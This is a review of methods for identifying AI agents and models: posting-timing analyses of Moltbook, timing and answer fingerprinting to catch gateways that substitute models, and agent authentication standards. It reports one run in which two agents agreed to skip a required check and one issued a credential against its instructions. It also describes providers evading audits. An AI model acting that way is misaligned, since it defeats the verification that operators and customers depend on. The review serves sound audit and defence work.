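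The average does not show how poorly the weakest classifier did on the wireless-mouse task. All 47 of its mistakes came from that task, where it classified 39% of the script visits as agents. A service that relied on it to admit agents would have let those scripts in.

All four classifiers recognised every human visit, but the test had only 24, from four people who each did three tasks twice. Even if the visits were independent, a classifier that missed 5% of human visits would have about a 29% chance of getting all 24 right. The people also used their own computers, so details such as screen size may have helped the classifiers recognise them.

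The test used the same scripts and agents that the classifiers had been trained on, and all three agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 family of models. The results therefore show that a classifier can recognise familiar programs doing a new task, but not how it would classify an agent it wasn't trained on. Xu and Li say that a larger study is needed, and that a script that reproduced an agent's behaviour could score highly without using a model.

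### Measuring an account's rhythm

Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, offers far more data, but nobody has labelled it. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of 226,938 posts from the forum's first two weeks to estimate which accounts people were steering. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent on a regular schedule, called its heartbeat. Li reasons that an agent left to itself will post at fairly even intervals, and that instructions to post from its owner will make those intervals irregular.

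The measure is the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. Suppose two accounts each make six posts over 20 hours:

- The first has intervals of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 hours. The mean is 4 hours, the standard deviation is 0.63, and the CoV is 0.16.
- The second has intervals of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours. The mean is again 4 hours, but the standard deviation is 6, and the CoV is 1.5.

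Li treats a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. Li classified only accounts with at least five posts, which excluded 82% of accounts. Of the remaining 9,838, 15.3% fell into the autonomous group, 54.8% into the human-influenced group, and the rest in between. Li concludes that people were behind most of the posts that made Moltbook famous, including those about machine consciousness and a lobster religion, partly because none of these topics began with a clearly autonomous account.

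Everything depends on whether unprompted agents really do post evenly. An agent that wakes on schedule can decide that it has nothing to add. If it posts at each waking with probability p, independently of what it did before, its CoV will be about

√(1 − p)

so it has to post at more than three-quarters of its wakings to get below 0.5. An agent that posts half the time has a CoV of about 0.71, even if no person ever intervenes.

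An agent's posting intervals can also vary because its owner switches the computer off. Suppose an agent posts every hour from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. on a laptop that its owner closes for the night. Each day then has seven one-hour intervals and one 17-hour interval, which gives a CoV of about 1.76. Li's method would class this agent as human-influenced, although every post was automatic.

Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, gives further innocent reasons for uneven posting, such as replying when another account mentions the agent, retrying after a rate limit, or running out of tokens. Agents known to be run by researchers have had similar interruptions. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes a week-long experiment on Moltbook in which the software woke each agent every 20 minutes, which should have produced 504 sessions per agent. There were only about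 400, and the researchers restarted some by hand, occasionally at a different frequency.

Lewis argues that regular posting can settle whether an account is automated, while irregular posting is only evidence. He is right about regular posting if the alternative is a person typing each post. But a script on a timer posts more regularly than any agent, so a low coefficient of variation (CoV) can't show that an account is run by an agent rather than a script. Faking a steady rhythm also wouldn't take the "sustained effort" Li suggests, because an ordinary computer can run a program every four hours without any effort from its owner.

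### The 44-hour shutdown

Li compared the timing classes with the wording of the posts and the social media profiles of the accounts' owners, and found no significant association with either. The main support for the method is therefore a shutdown that Li calls a natural experiment. After security researchers found Moltbook's database exposed, the site went offline and cancelled every agent's API key, as VKTR's *Moltbook, "the homepage for the agent internet"* also reports. According to Li, the shutdown lasted about 44 hours and ended on 3 February 2026. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to mean that accounts run by people came back first.

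The reset makes that difficult to conclude. If every key stopped working, a scheduled agent needed its owner's help as much as one prompted by hand. The order in which accounts returned would then show how quickly their owners noticed the problem. Li says that the regular agents had to wait for their owners to re-authenticate them. But Li also explains why 47.9% of accounts looked autonomous between 3 and 6 February by saying that these agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before people did. These statements contradict each other. Li also doesn't explain why 36.9% of accounts are irregular in this comparison but 54.8% are in the main result.

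The dates are doubtful too. The methods section says the site went offline at 17:35 UTC on 31 January, which would mean a shutdown of about 68 hours. The introduction gives 1 February, which fits the 44 hours. Either way, Moltbook should have been silent all day on 2 February, but it wasn't. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) quotes a post from that day, *MoltNet* (2026) lists four separate datasets that cover it, and *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) even reports a spike in activity. Li's own paper counts 101 comments from four spam accounts on 2 February. There probably was an outage, but it can't have lasted as long as Li believed.

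If the shutdown was counted as an interval between posts, it would have distorted the classification it was supposed to confirm. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours for two weeks, except for one 44-hour gap while the site is down. It has 73 intervals of 4 hours and one of 44, so its CoV is 1.02. Li describes removing only intervals shorter than a second, which would leave the 44-hour gap in the data, and the agent would count as human-influenced because of the shutdown alone.

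### Irregular posting as a sign of automation

Zerhoudi and colleagues used the same measure and came close to the opposite conclusion. They examined the posts and comments of the 100 most active accounts still posting near the end of a 40-day period. Ninety-nine were irregular, which they defined as a CoV of at least 0.7. They took the irregularity as a sign of automation because the intervals were so short. One account had made 58,995 posts and comments with a median interval of 0.012 seconds, and 26% of all the intervals were under a second.

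Zerhoudi and colleagues also compared the timing with a Poisson process, in which events happen independently at a constant average rate. An agent that decided about each new post without regard to what it had just done might behave roughly like this. The real accounts had far more very short intervals, and also more long ones, than a Poisson process would produce. Zerhoudi and colleagues infer that the accounts were sending comments in batches.

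Batches can make an agent on a regular schedule look irregular. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and sends ten comments, one second apart. Its CoV is about 3, twice that of the erratic account in the earlier example. Li left comments out to avoid mixing an agent's schedule with its reactions to other posts. The two papers measured different things, so their figures can both be correct.

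Li assumes that a person's involvement shows up as irregular timing, while Zerhoudi and colleagues assume that no person could be responsible for intervals of a fraction of a second. Nobody can type that fast, but the intervals measure the time between submissions, not how long the comments took to write. A person can write 20 comments in an afternoon and have a program send them all at once.

For the same reason, short intervals don't show that an account is a script. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that short intervals fit automated scripts better than agents that "read, think, and then post". They also found that comments shared very little vocabulary with the posts they answered, which is evidence that many were generic. But a language model can also prepare several replies and send them together. Lewis describes an account called eudaemon_0 that made 6,224 comments in 11 days. Two of them,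 of 704 and 763 characters, arrived less than a millisecond apart. Its comments responded to particular conversations, and Lewis considers it a genuine agent. Moltbook briefly suspended it for failing one of the site's tests for AI.

Li found similar speeds in the four spam accounts, which posted 131,399 comments, almost all on 5 February. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li attributes all four accounts to one person running a script. Zerhoudi and colleagues treat very fast posting as evidence of a script, Lewis as evidence of an agent, and Li as evidence of a human operator. Each may be right about the accounts in question, but the timing is compatible with all three explanations.

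Li and Lewis seem to have classified the same account differently. Li traces Moltbook's talk of consciousness to a post from 28 January about "error correction" in several fields, and classes it as probably seeded by a person because the post's author posted irregularly. The description matches a post by an account called Dominus. Lewis found that Dominus posted two comments 0.43 seconds apart that night, the second 601 characters long, and treats this as a sign of a machine. Both could be partly right if the account's owner told the agent what to write about and then left it to post the results.

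### No record of who was posting

Researchers would need to know who or what prompted each post to decide between these readings, and Moltbook's public data doesn't include this. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 61 days of activity, says its data cannot show whether an agent is fully autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found posting volumes that suggest a lot of automation, but did not check that the accounts were non-human. Price and colleagues found that more than half of posts fell within the same six hours of the day, but decline to say who was behind any account. The timing could mean that people were awake and prompting their agents, or only that their computers were on.

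An account may also have had more than one author. An owner could post by hand with the agent's key, and a stranger could do the same until Wiz reported the exposed database. A CoV calculated from all of the account's posts would then combine the timing of different authors.

Li acknowledges the lack of labelled examples and suggests experiments in which researchers know which agents people have prompted. Xu and Li ran the scripts and agents themselves, so they had such labels, but only for short shopping trips. A useful study of Moltbook accounts would have to run for weeks and include agents on laptops, scripts on timers, and people who prompt their agents now and then.

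It would also have to define autonomy. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that an agent's owner writes the files that set its beliefs, topics and posting rules. Suppose an owner adds an instruction to praise a particular cryptocurrency every four hours and never intervenes again. The posts would arrive at even intervals, so Li's method would class the agent as autonomous, even though the owner chose both the message and the schedule.

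## Can timing show which language model is answering?

Anyone can run a known language model and record when it sends its text, which provides the labeled data that nobody could get for the accounts on Moltbook. Researchers have used such recordings to test whether timing can identify the model behind a service.

This matters to customers because they rarely see the machine that runs the model they pay for. Their request names a model and may pass through a gateway, a reseller that offers several developers' models through one account. The gateway, or the provider behind it, could save money through model substitution, which means running a smaller model, or an altered copy of the right one, while charging the full price.

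### One token at a time

*Mirage* (2026) describes two stages in producing an answer. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token. In the second, called decoding, it produces the other tokens one by one, because each depends on all those before it. If the service streams its text, the customer can measure the time to the first token and then the inter-token time, which is the interval between one token and the next. An answer of N tokens takes

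T = T_first + Δ₂ + Δ₃ + … + Δ_N

where Δ₂ is the wait for the second token, and so on. If the first token takes half a second and the others 40 milliseconds each, 300 tokens take about 12.5 seconds.

A bigger model does more arithmetic for each token, so it is usually slower on the same hardware. *HARISSA* (2026) measured several models on one Nvidia A40 graphics card, and *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) gives averages for two models in a live service. In the table, "B" stands for billions of weights.

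| Model | Where it ran | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | A40 | 7.9 ms |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | A40 | 17.1 ms |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | A40 | 30.5 ms |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | A40 | 49.6 ms |
| Cogito v1 8B | A40 | 28.0 ms |
| An 8B model | Live service | 11 ms |
| A 70B model | Live service | 42 ms |

Bigger models are slower within each setting, but the 70B model in the live service was faster than the 27B model on the A40. A customer who measures 45 milliseconds per token therefore learns little about the model's size without knowing the hardware.

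### The rhythm of 26 models

In *LLMs Have Rhythm*, Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) first timed 16 small models, with 1 to 9 billion weights, on the same graphics card. The average time between tokens ranged from 2.9 milliseconds for Llama 3.2 1B to 9.9 milliseconds for Gemma 2 9B. Most models kept a very steady pace, with a standard deviation below one millisecond. Speed depended on architecture as well as size. A 3B model from IBM's Granite family took 7.2 milliseconds per token, slightly longer than the 8B version of Llama 3. On the same computer's main processor, the models took 20 to 140 milliseconds per token, roughly ten times as long.

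The differences were much harder to see over the internet. With the models in Qatar and the client in Sweden, the average interval between packets was 57 to 176 milliseconds, and the standard deviation was 100 to 306. A constant network delay doesn't change the average interval, and random delays mostly cancel out over a long reply, so the longer intervals probably come from the connection putting 13 to 20 tokens into each packet. The slower models still had longer average intervals, but measuring them takes a lot of text. If the intervals vary independently, 400 packets from Gemma 2 9B would be enough to estimate its average to within about 306/√400 ≈ 15 milliseconds, and they would take 70 seconds to arrive.

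Alhazbi and colleagues trained a neural network on 36 measurements of the traffic, such as the average interval, its regularity and the largest burst. The neural network processes about 13 seconds of traffic at a time. It recognised most of the small models well, but often confused the closely related Phi models.

They then recorded ten proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral through the companies' own websites. They trained the network on about 50 minutes of traffic per model and tested it on new recordings. The F1 score measures accuracy from 0 to 1, or 0% to 100%, and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The average F1 score, weighted by the amount of data for each model, was:

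- 85% for recordings from another day
- 74% for recordings from Sweden, when the training data came from Qatar
- 71% for recordings through a VPN, which sent the traffic through a server in Germany

Guessing among ten models would be right about 10% of the time, so the recordings clearly contain information about the source, but it is less clear that this information is about the model. The 36 measurements include packet sizes, which depend partly on how each company's website formats and bundles its text. Many of the mistakes were between models from the same company, as one would expect if the network was partly identifying the company's servers. Running all ten models on the same servers would show whether the models themselves can be told apart, but only their developers could do that.

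The network can also identify only ten models. If a provider substitutes an eleventh, the network will label it as one of those ten.

### The same model at a different speed

Commercial servers work on many customers' requests at once, in what engineers call a batch. This uses the hardware efficiently but slows down each request. Kong, Shavit and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, describe the effect with a short formula. Let L be the average time for a complete request, C₁ the part of it that does not depend on load, and C₂ the extra time that each request in progress adds. With B requests in progress,

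L = C₁ + B × C₂

The customer can't see B, but in a stable queue it equals the number of requests arriving per second, R, multiplied by the time each one stays. Replacing B with R × L and rearranging gives

L = C₁ / (1 − R × C₂)

A request takes twice as long as on an idle server when R × C₂ is 0.5, and five times as long when it is 0.8. The formula fitted measurements from several model families well until the server became overloaded.

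*What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models?* (2026) reports an even sharper change in a model called Ouro, whose time per token increased 4.3-fold when its load rose from two requests a second to four. That is more than the 2.9-fold difference between the 4B and 27B versions of Qwen 3.5 on the A40. New serving software then cut Ouro's time per token at four requests a second from about 230 milliseconds to 41. A customer who timed the service before and after the upgrade might well have suspected a switch to a smaller model.

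Speculative decoding changes the pattern of arrivals as well as the speed. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. The server keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one that the large model rejects, and the large model then supplies one more itself. If the small model drafts k tokens and the large one accepts each with probability α, the average number of tokens gained per check is

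E = (1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α)

With four drafted tokens, the large model produces an average of 4.1 tokens per pass for very predictable text (α = 0.9) and 1.9 for less predictable text (α = 0.5). The same large model on the same hardware can therefore produce one passage about twice as fast as another, with the tokens arriving in clumps.

The speed advantage of speculative decoding usually shrinks as the server gets busier, because drafting and checking add work that competes with other requests. Kong and colleagues note that speculation can make a busy server slower than ordinary decoding. They also found that the best draft length is shorter on a busy server than on a quiet one, so a well-run service might change its settings during the day. These changes in speed and settings can all happen while the provider keeps serving the model the customer asked for.

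Alhazbi and colleagues acknowledge that hardware strongly affects the rhythm. They argue that a provider's hardware rarely changes, and that an auditor can record the model again when it does. This could work for a company that runs its own servers. But a gateway's customer doesn't know when the hardware has changed, and can't be sure that a new recording comes from the genuine model.

### Fourteen models in one browser program

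A website can record an AI agent's clicks, scrolls and keypresses, but not the tokens its model generates. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these actions are enough to identify the model. Fourteen models each attempted 1,050 tasks, drawn from two sets of questions to answer using Wikipedia and two sets of products to find on Amazon. All the models used the same harness, the software that feeds a model observations and carries out its actions.

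The paper reports an average F1 score across all 14 models of between 73% and 79%, depending on the task, compared with about 7% for guessing. The highest score, 96%, was for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one of the Wikipedia sets. The site also has to record many events to identify a model reliably. The average score was 27% after ten events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100.

The most useful measurements were mainly of timing, such as how much the intervals between actions varied and how long the agent took to start acting. When Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays, a classifier trained on visits without delays became much less accurate. After they retrained it on visits with delays, it recovered most of its accuracy by relying more on what the agents did, including where they clicked and which keys they pressed.

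Changing the harness had a much bigger effect. The researchers repeated part of the experiment on six models with a second harness, Browser Use, which gives the model a page's text as well as screenshots:

| Training data | Test data | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| One harness | Same harness | 80–83% |
| One harness | The other harness | 10–21% |
| Both harnesses | Either harness | 74–81% |

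Guessing among six models would give about 17%, so a classifier trained on one harness was almost useless on the other. Training on both solved the problem for those two, but agents visiting a website would use many more, and developers keep updating them. The classifier recognises a combination of model and harness, so an operator could make its agent unrecognisable by updating only the harness.

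Identification also depended on the task and the site. With all 14 models, training on one set of Wikipedia questions and testing on the other reduced the score to 41–50%. Training on one website and testing on the other reduced it to 26–30%.

Changing the serving software mattered less. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran three open models with two common serving programs, and a classifier trained on one program still scored 83–84% on the other. They did not vary the type of graphics card or the servers' location. Five of the 14 models also ran on outside companies' servers, so the classifier may have recognised some of them partly by the speed of those servers.

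The classifier also has difficulty recognising that a model is new. The researchers left each model out of training in turn and tested whether the classifier could tell that the missing model's visits came from an unknown model. It usually did better than chance, but often not by much. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to recognise when it was included in training, but when it was left out, it looked less unusual to the classifier than the known models did on three of the four tasks.

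### Asking questions instead

Auditors can avoid many of these problems by looking at what a model writes, because a busy server delays the text but usually doesn't change it much.

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses very short answers to tell models apart. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, most models return some numbers much more often than others. Qwen3-Max returned 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47. Bruckner tested 165 models in four languages on ten such tasks, including random colours, cities and coin flips. An auditor can collect answers from a service and measure how far their distribution is from the claimed model's.

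False acceptances and false rejections were both 7.3% at the setting where they were equally common. Using only eight of the 40 combinations of task and language, or about 120 questions, raised both rates to 10.6%. These figures come from comparing two halves of the same model's answers, collected over the same period and mostly from the same mix of providers. Comparing answers from different providers was harder, and the AUC (here, the probability that a genuine match looks closer than a false one) fell from 0.971 to 0.880.

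An error rate of 7.3% produces many false alarms if substitution is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 services run the wrong model. The test would catch about 93 of them but also flag about 723 services that run the right model, so only about one alarm in nine would be correct.

Bruckner recorded how long each answer took but used the times only to look for services that replay stored answers, which would give the same answer every time, almost instantly. Of 2,040 cases in which a model always gave the same answer, only 14 were unusually fast for that model, and Bruckner attributes all 14 to ordinary changes in load. Timing is more useful for detecting replayed answers than for identifying a model, because nearly instant answers would be hard to explain if the model were generating each one afresh.

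*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identifies models by their answers to everyday questions such as "Name a sound", which each model tends to answer in its own way. Using one answer to each of 40 questions, the method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of tests. Adding an instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant" lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. This matters because providers sometimes add text that the customer can't see.

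Parikh then checked 96 services for 13 open models, sold through the gateway OpenRouter, at a total cost of $7.20. The answers matched the claimed model in 92 cases. One of the other four seems to have been the right model with its reasoning switched off, and two remain unexplained. The fourth was sold as Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers matched Google's Gemma 4, and Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates. The service also called itself Gemma 4 when asked. Models divide text into tokens differently, and the service charged for the number of tokens that Gemma 4 would count. This token count is much stronger evidence than an unusual speed, because a busy server doesn't change how many tokens a sentence contains.

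### Ten gateways

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports more signs of substitution. Its tool, GateScope, sends 55 questions about mathematics, science, recent events and geography, and examines both the answers and the steps leading to them. GateScope averaged an F1 score of 0.968 on 24 models from official services.

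They then tested ten commercial gateways. GateScope identified 97% of the official service's GPT-5 answers as GPT-5. For the nine gateways that offered the model, the share ranged from 13% to 97%. A low share doesn't prove that a gateway substituted another model, since hidden instructions can also change a model's answers. Parikh cites a study in which added text caused two earlier tests to reject genuine models 67% and 53% of the time. Still, hidden instructions alone seem unlikely to explain a share as low as 13%.

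Lin and colleagues also measured response times, but treat them only as a supporting signal because load, routing and the network affect them too. Their results for GPT-4o justify this caution. The table compares the official service with three gateways, whose names the paper disguises. It shows the coefficient of variation of the time taken to answer mathematics questions. Li applied the same measure to Moltbook.

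| Service | Answers identified as GPT-4o | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Official service | 98% | 0.63 |
| Gateway A | 62% | 0.68 |
| Gateway B | 93% | 0.92 |
| Gateway C | 47% | 1.10 |

An auditor who looked only at timing would have suspected gateways B and C. The suspicion of C would probably have been justified, but B's answers mostly looked genuine. Gateway A would have seemed normal, although more than a third of its answers did not look like GPT-4o's.

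However, the response times look odd. At the official service and at each of the ten gateways, the slowest answer to the mathematics questions took 45.5 to 45.8 times as long as the fastest. On the geography questions, the official service and three of the gateways have exactly the same fastest time, slowest time and coefficient of variation. Independent measurements would be very unlikely to agree so closely. The figures may have been rescaled, and they are weak evidence about any particular gateway.

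### Substitutes that are nearly the same

A provider can also save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights less precisely to use less memory. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried to distinguish four models from their quantized versions by the text they produced. They trained classifiers on 10,000 examples of each version, and accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7% in all 32 comparisons, no better than chance. Earlier researchers had used the same approach to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy.

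A statistical comparison of many answers did better on large models, but only when the provider substituted the model consistently. When 20% of the answers came from the quantized version, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate for an honest provider.

Log probabilities, which show how likely each token was according to the model, are more revealing. To use them, the customer needs a copy of the model for comparison and a provider that discloses them. In March 2025, several large providers, including Anthropic and Mistral, did not disclose them. Even with identical weights, the values varied somewhat between types of graphics card and versions of the serving software.

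Quantized models often run faster even when their text looks the same, but a quieter server or speculative decoding would also speed up an unquantized model. Neither Alhazbi and colleagues nor Lugoloobi and colleagues compared a model with its own quantized version.

Cai and colleagues measured speed only to find out how much hardware attestation would slow a model down. Running Llama 3 8B in a graphics processor's protected mode reduced its speed from 117 to 99 tokens a second for a single request, but by less than 3% with 64 requests at once. A provider that adopted attestation to show which model it was running could therefore make the model slightly slower than an auditor who relied on timing would expect.

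### When the provider wants to deceive

In most of these experiments, nobody was trying to fool the test. The researchers had labelled samples of each model, and the models ran normally. Recognising a known model under those conditions is much easier than verifying a model's identity when the provider profits if the test gets it wrong.

Alhazbi and colleagues consider a dishonest service that advertises its own advanced model but secretly forwards every prompt to a well-known provider. The service passes on the known model's rhythm, and the auditor detects the fraud by recognising that rhythm. In distance bounding, by contrast, the verifier detects a relay by the delay it adds. Alhazbi and colleagues assume that the service won't disguise the rhythm, because doing so would make the service worse to use and arouse suspicion. This assumption is doubtful because inter-token times are often a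 few hundredths of a second, and customers are unlikely to notice changes on that scale.

Substitution to save money is harder to catch, because the cheaper model is usually faster and the provider can slow it down. If text arrived faster than the claimed model could produce it, that could be good evidence of substitution. But, as with a time-lock puzzle, the customer doesn't know the highest speed anyone can achieve, and new chips and better serving software keep raising it.

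Content checks are also weaker against a provider that expects them. Bruckner distinguishes providers that ignore audits, those that recognise published audit questions and send them to the genuine model, and those that imitate the genuine model's answers. Rewording the questions should help against the second group, though Bruckner has not tested this. He argues that imitating a model on arbitrary questions would amount to running it. That may be too optimistic, because a provider only has to imitate the model well enough to pass the audit. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a weaker model to pass such tests.

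One advantage of timing over questions is that a customer can time every reply during ordinary use, so the provider can't behave well only during audits. Timing is therefore useful for noticing accidents. A company with an honest provider could record its usual inter-token times and investigate any sudden change, which might come from an update that sends requests to the wrong model. The one-word questions would then be a cheap way to check. A dishonest provider, however, controls the timing of every reply, and a model's usual inter-token times aren't secret, because any customer can record them.

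The travel firm's agent might not be able to measure a rhythm, since the supposed airline agent could send each message complete instead of streaming it. Even if the travel firm's agent identified the model correctly, an impostor could have rented the same model the airline uses.

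## How do AI agents authenticate one another, and what could a timed test add?

The standards that AI agents use to authenticate one another rely mostly on web domains and secret keys, because an impostor posing as an airline's agent can rent the same model the airline uses but doesn't control the airline's domain or have its keys.

### One booking in four steps

Suppose the travel firm's agent has to book a seat, and both companies follow current standards. It must first find the airline's agent. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for passing messages and tasks between different companies' agents. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts the protocol and says more than 150 organisations support it.

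An A2A agent has an agent card, a file at a fixed place on its owner's website. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must include the agent's name, its skills and the address where it takes messages. Security requirements and a digital signature are optional. If the travel firm's agent downloads the card from the airline's website, it learns that whoever controls the site published those claims, which nobody has tested. Xu and colleagues point out that a person or a script's operator could publish a card claiming full reasoning abilities. A2A also keeps an agent's workings private by design. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents cooperate "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations".

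The agent then opens an encrypted TLS connection. The airline's server presents a certificate for its domain and proves that it holds the matching private key. The travel firm has to trust that the certificate authority, the organisation that issued the certificate, checked who controls the domain. This step exposes an impostor only if the travel firm's agent already knows the airline's real domain, because an impostor can get a valid certificate for a domain with a similar name.

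TLS normally authenticates only the server, so the airline still knows nothing about its caller. The third step is an access token. The travel firm registers with the airline in advance and receives the token, a string it attaches to its requests. The token shows that the airline granted somebody access, and often what that access allows. Most tokens work for anyone who has a copy, so the airline relies on the travel firm to keep its token secret.

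The last step is a signed request under Web Bot Auth, which *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes in detail. The travel firm publishes a public key on its website. Its agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the public key's address. The airline fetches the public key to check the signature. Unlike a token, a signed request needs no earlier arrangement between the companies, and the private key never leaves the travel firm.

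A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed certain parts of the request. At minimum, these are roughly the name of the receiving site, the times when the signature was made and expires, and the address of the key. Meunier and Major recommend that a signature last no more than 24 hours. Until it expires, anyone who has seen the request could attach the signature to a different booking and send it to the same airline. The travel firm can prevent this by also signing a hash of the message, and the airline can demand a fresh random number, but the draft requires neither. If the key leaks, the travel firm can only remove it from the website and wait for other sites to refresh their copies.

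| Step | What it shows | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Agent card | The site's controller published these claims | The airline, about its own agent |
| TLS connection | The server holds a key for this domain | The certificate authority |
| Access token | The caller has a token the airline issued | The travel firm, to guard the token |
| Signed request | Someone with the travel firm's key signed part of the request | The travel firm, to guard the key and its website |

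The first two steps identify the airline to the travel firm, and the other two identify the travel firm to the airline. The steps work well when the travel firm makes the first contact. If a stranger contacts the firm claiming to be the airline's agent, the firm's safest response is to end the conversation and connect to the airline's known domain, just as a bank customer should hang up and call the number on the back of their card.

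### Credentials that an agent carries

Some agents have no website or move between platforms. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) tests a system that gives every agent its own identity.

A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that an agent creates for itself. It points to a public document containing the agent's public keys, often stored on a distributed ledger (a database that several organisations run together). The agent proves the name is its own by signing with the matching private key. Because anybody can create a DID, the signature shows only that the agent has the key.

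A verifiable credential adds a statement about the agent, signed by an issuer that others may recognise. The airline could sign one stating that a particular DID belongs to its booking agent. The travel firm's agent would check the airline's signature and confirm that the other agent holds the key for that DID. It wouldn't need to contact the airline, because it could get the airline's public key from the ledger.

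Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues set up two organisations with two agents each. In each organisation, one agent issued a credential to the other. Agents from the two organisations then authenticated each other over A2A. OpenAI models directed the whole procedure and called separate tools for the cryptography, which a language model can't do by itself. For each model, the researchers ran each in-house procedure 100 times and the exchange between organisations 10 times.

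Agents using GPT-4.1 completed nearly all the exchanges between organisations but often failed at the in-house procedure in one of the two organisations. Some agents forgot data they had already received, and others waited indefinitely for more. Sometimes a model misspelled a field while copying a credential, which made the signature invalid.

In one run, an agent failed to authenticate itself, and the two agents agreed that checking only one of them was enough. One then issued the other a credential, against its instructions. This happened once in hundreds of runs in which nobody was trying to provoke it. An attacker would try to provoke it and could make repeated attempts.

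The researchers plan to have ordinary fixed code exchange the credentials, while the model decides when to start a dialogue and what to share. That should be safer, and probably much faster, since the ledger lookups and cryptography took under 1% of the time and the models took most of the rest. But then no language model would be involved in proving the agent's identity, and a script could run the same code.

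Both sides still have to trust the ledger and each other's issuers. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues don't settle who decides which issuers deserve trust, but they suggest adapting the European Union's eIDAS regulation, which already provides for lists of trusted issuers for people and companies.

### Standards in late 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on Web Bot Auth in October 2025. The milestones in IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* called for an authentication standard to be ready for final review by 30 April 2026, but the group missed that date. Meunier and Major's text became a working-group draft only on 1 September, and it's still subject to change. Cloudflare, where Meunier works, already checks these signatures, and Visa has built a system for purchases by agents on top of them.

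Engineers also disagree about how much a bot should reveal. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for websites to separate wanted from unwanted bots, and to limit how often bots visit, without linking a request to a particular sender. Another IETF draft, announced by Sheffer, uses signed requests to authenticate programs that run across several clouds or companies.

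Otsuka and colleagues report that in January 2026 the World Wide Web Consortium, which maintains the standards for DIDs and verifiable credentials, published a list of threats to them. In March the Decentralized Identity Foundation took over MCP-I, which applies such credentials to the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026 and asked for comments. The paper proposed a project, rather than a new standard, to demonstrate how existing standards, such as the OAuth system for access tokens, could work for agents.

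### A valid key in the wrong hands

None of these methods shows what is using the key. An agent's private key normally belongs to its harness, not the model, so the harness would produce the same signature if its owner switched to a cheaper model, replaced the model with a script, or typed the messages by hand. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which also proposes decentralised identities for agents, acknowledges that current identity systems can't verifiably tell agents from people.

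*AgentDID* tries to narrow the gap by also checking, during the interaction, whether an agent's context and capabilities are still valid. Hardware attestation could also help if the travel firm knew which code to expect and trusted whoever had the machine.

How much the gap matters depends on why someone is asking. If the airline's key is verified, the airline is responsible for the passport number, whether an agent, a script or a clerk reads it. That responsibility probably matters more to the travel firm than what kind of party is answering. The gap is more serious on a forum like Moltbook, or when no known company is responsible for the key.

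### Agents that question each other

Xu and colleagues propose filling the gap with a two-way version of aCAPTCHA, their timed reading test. Each agent writes a challenge for the other and answers the one it receives, and both have to answer within the time bound, τ. There is no central server. An agent learns to act as verifier by reading a set of public instructions, which tell it to:

1. Write a dense technical passage of several hundred words or more, with a question that has one short answer.
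2. Give the passage and question to a separate copy of a model, and discard them if it reaches a different answer.
3. Send them to the other agent and start timing.
4. Accept if the reply matches the expected answer and arrives in time.

Further rounds are optional. Xu and colleagues expect any genuine agent to be able to answer the questions without instructions. They argue that the method can be public because every challenge is new.

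The paper reports no trial of this version. In all 20 recorded sessions, a server tested an agent with passages from a prepared library. The appendix includes a sample exchange in which the right answer arrives after 2.34 seconds, but only to illustrate the format.

Two-way testing would also double the opportunities for false rejection. Claude Code's results in the one-way trial suggest that it passed about 76.5% of rounds and 45% of three-round sessions. If both agents did equally well and their results were independent, both would pass a single round about 59% of the time and all three rounds about 20% of the time. The instructions for agents may make false rejection more likely because they allow only one form of each answer, ignoring differences in capitals and surrounding spaces. For the prepared library, Xu and colleagues wanted two to five acceptable forms, such as a number with and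 without its unit.

Writing the questions also takes time. Passages in the trial averaged 682 tokens, which would take a model 3 to 14 seconds to write at 50 to 200 tokens a second. The model then has to check the answer. Agents could prepare challenges in advance, but they would have to use each one only once.

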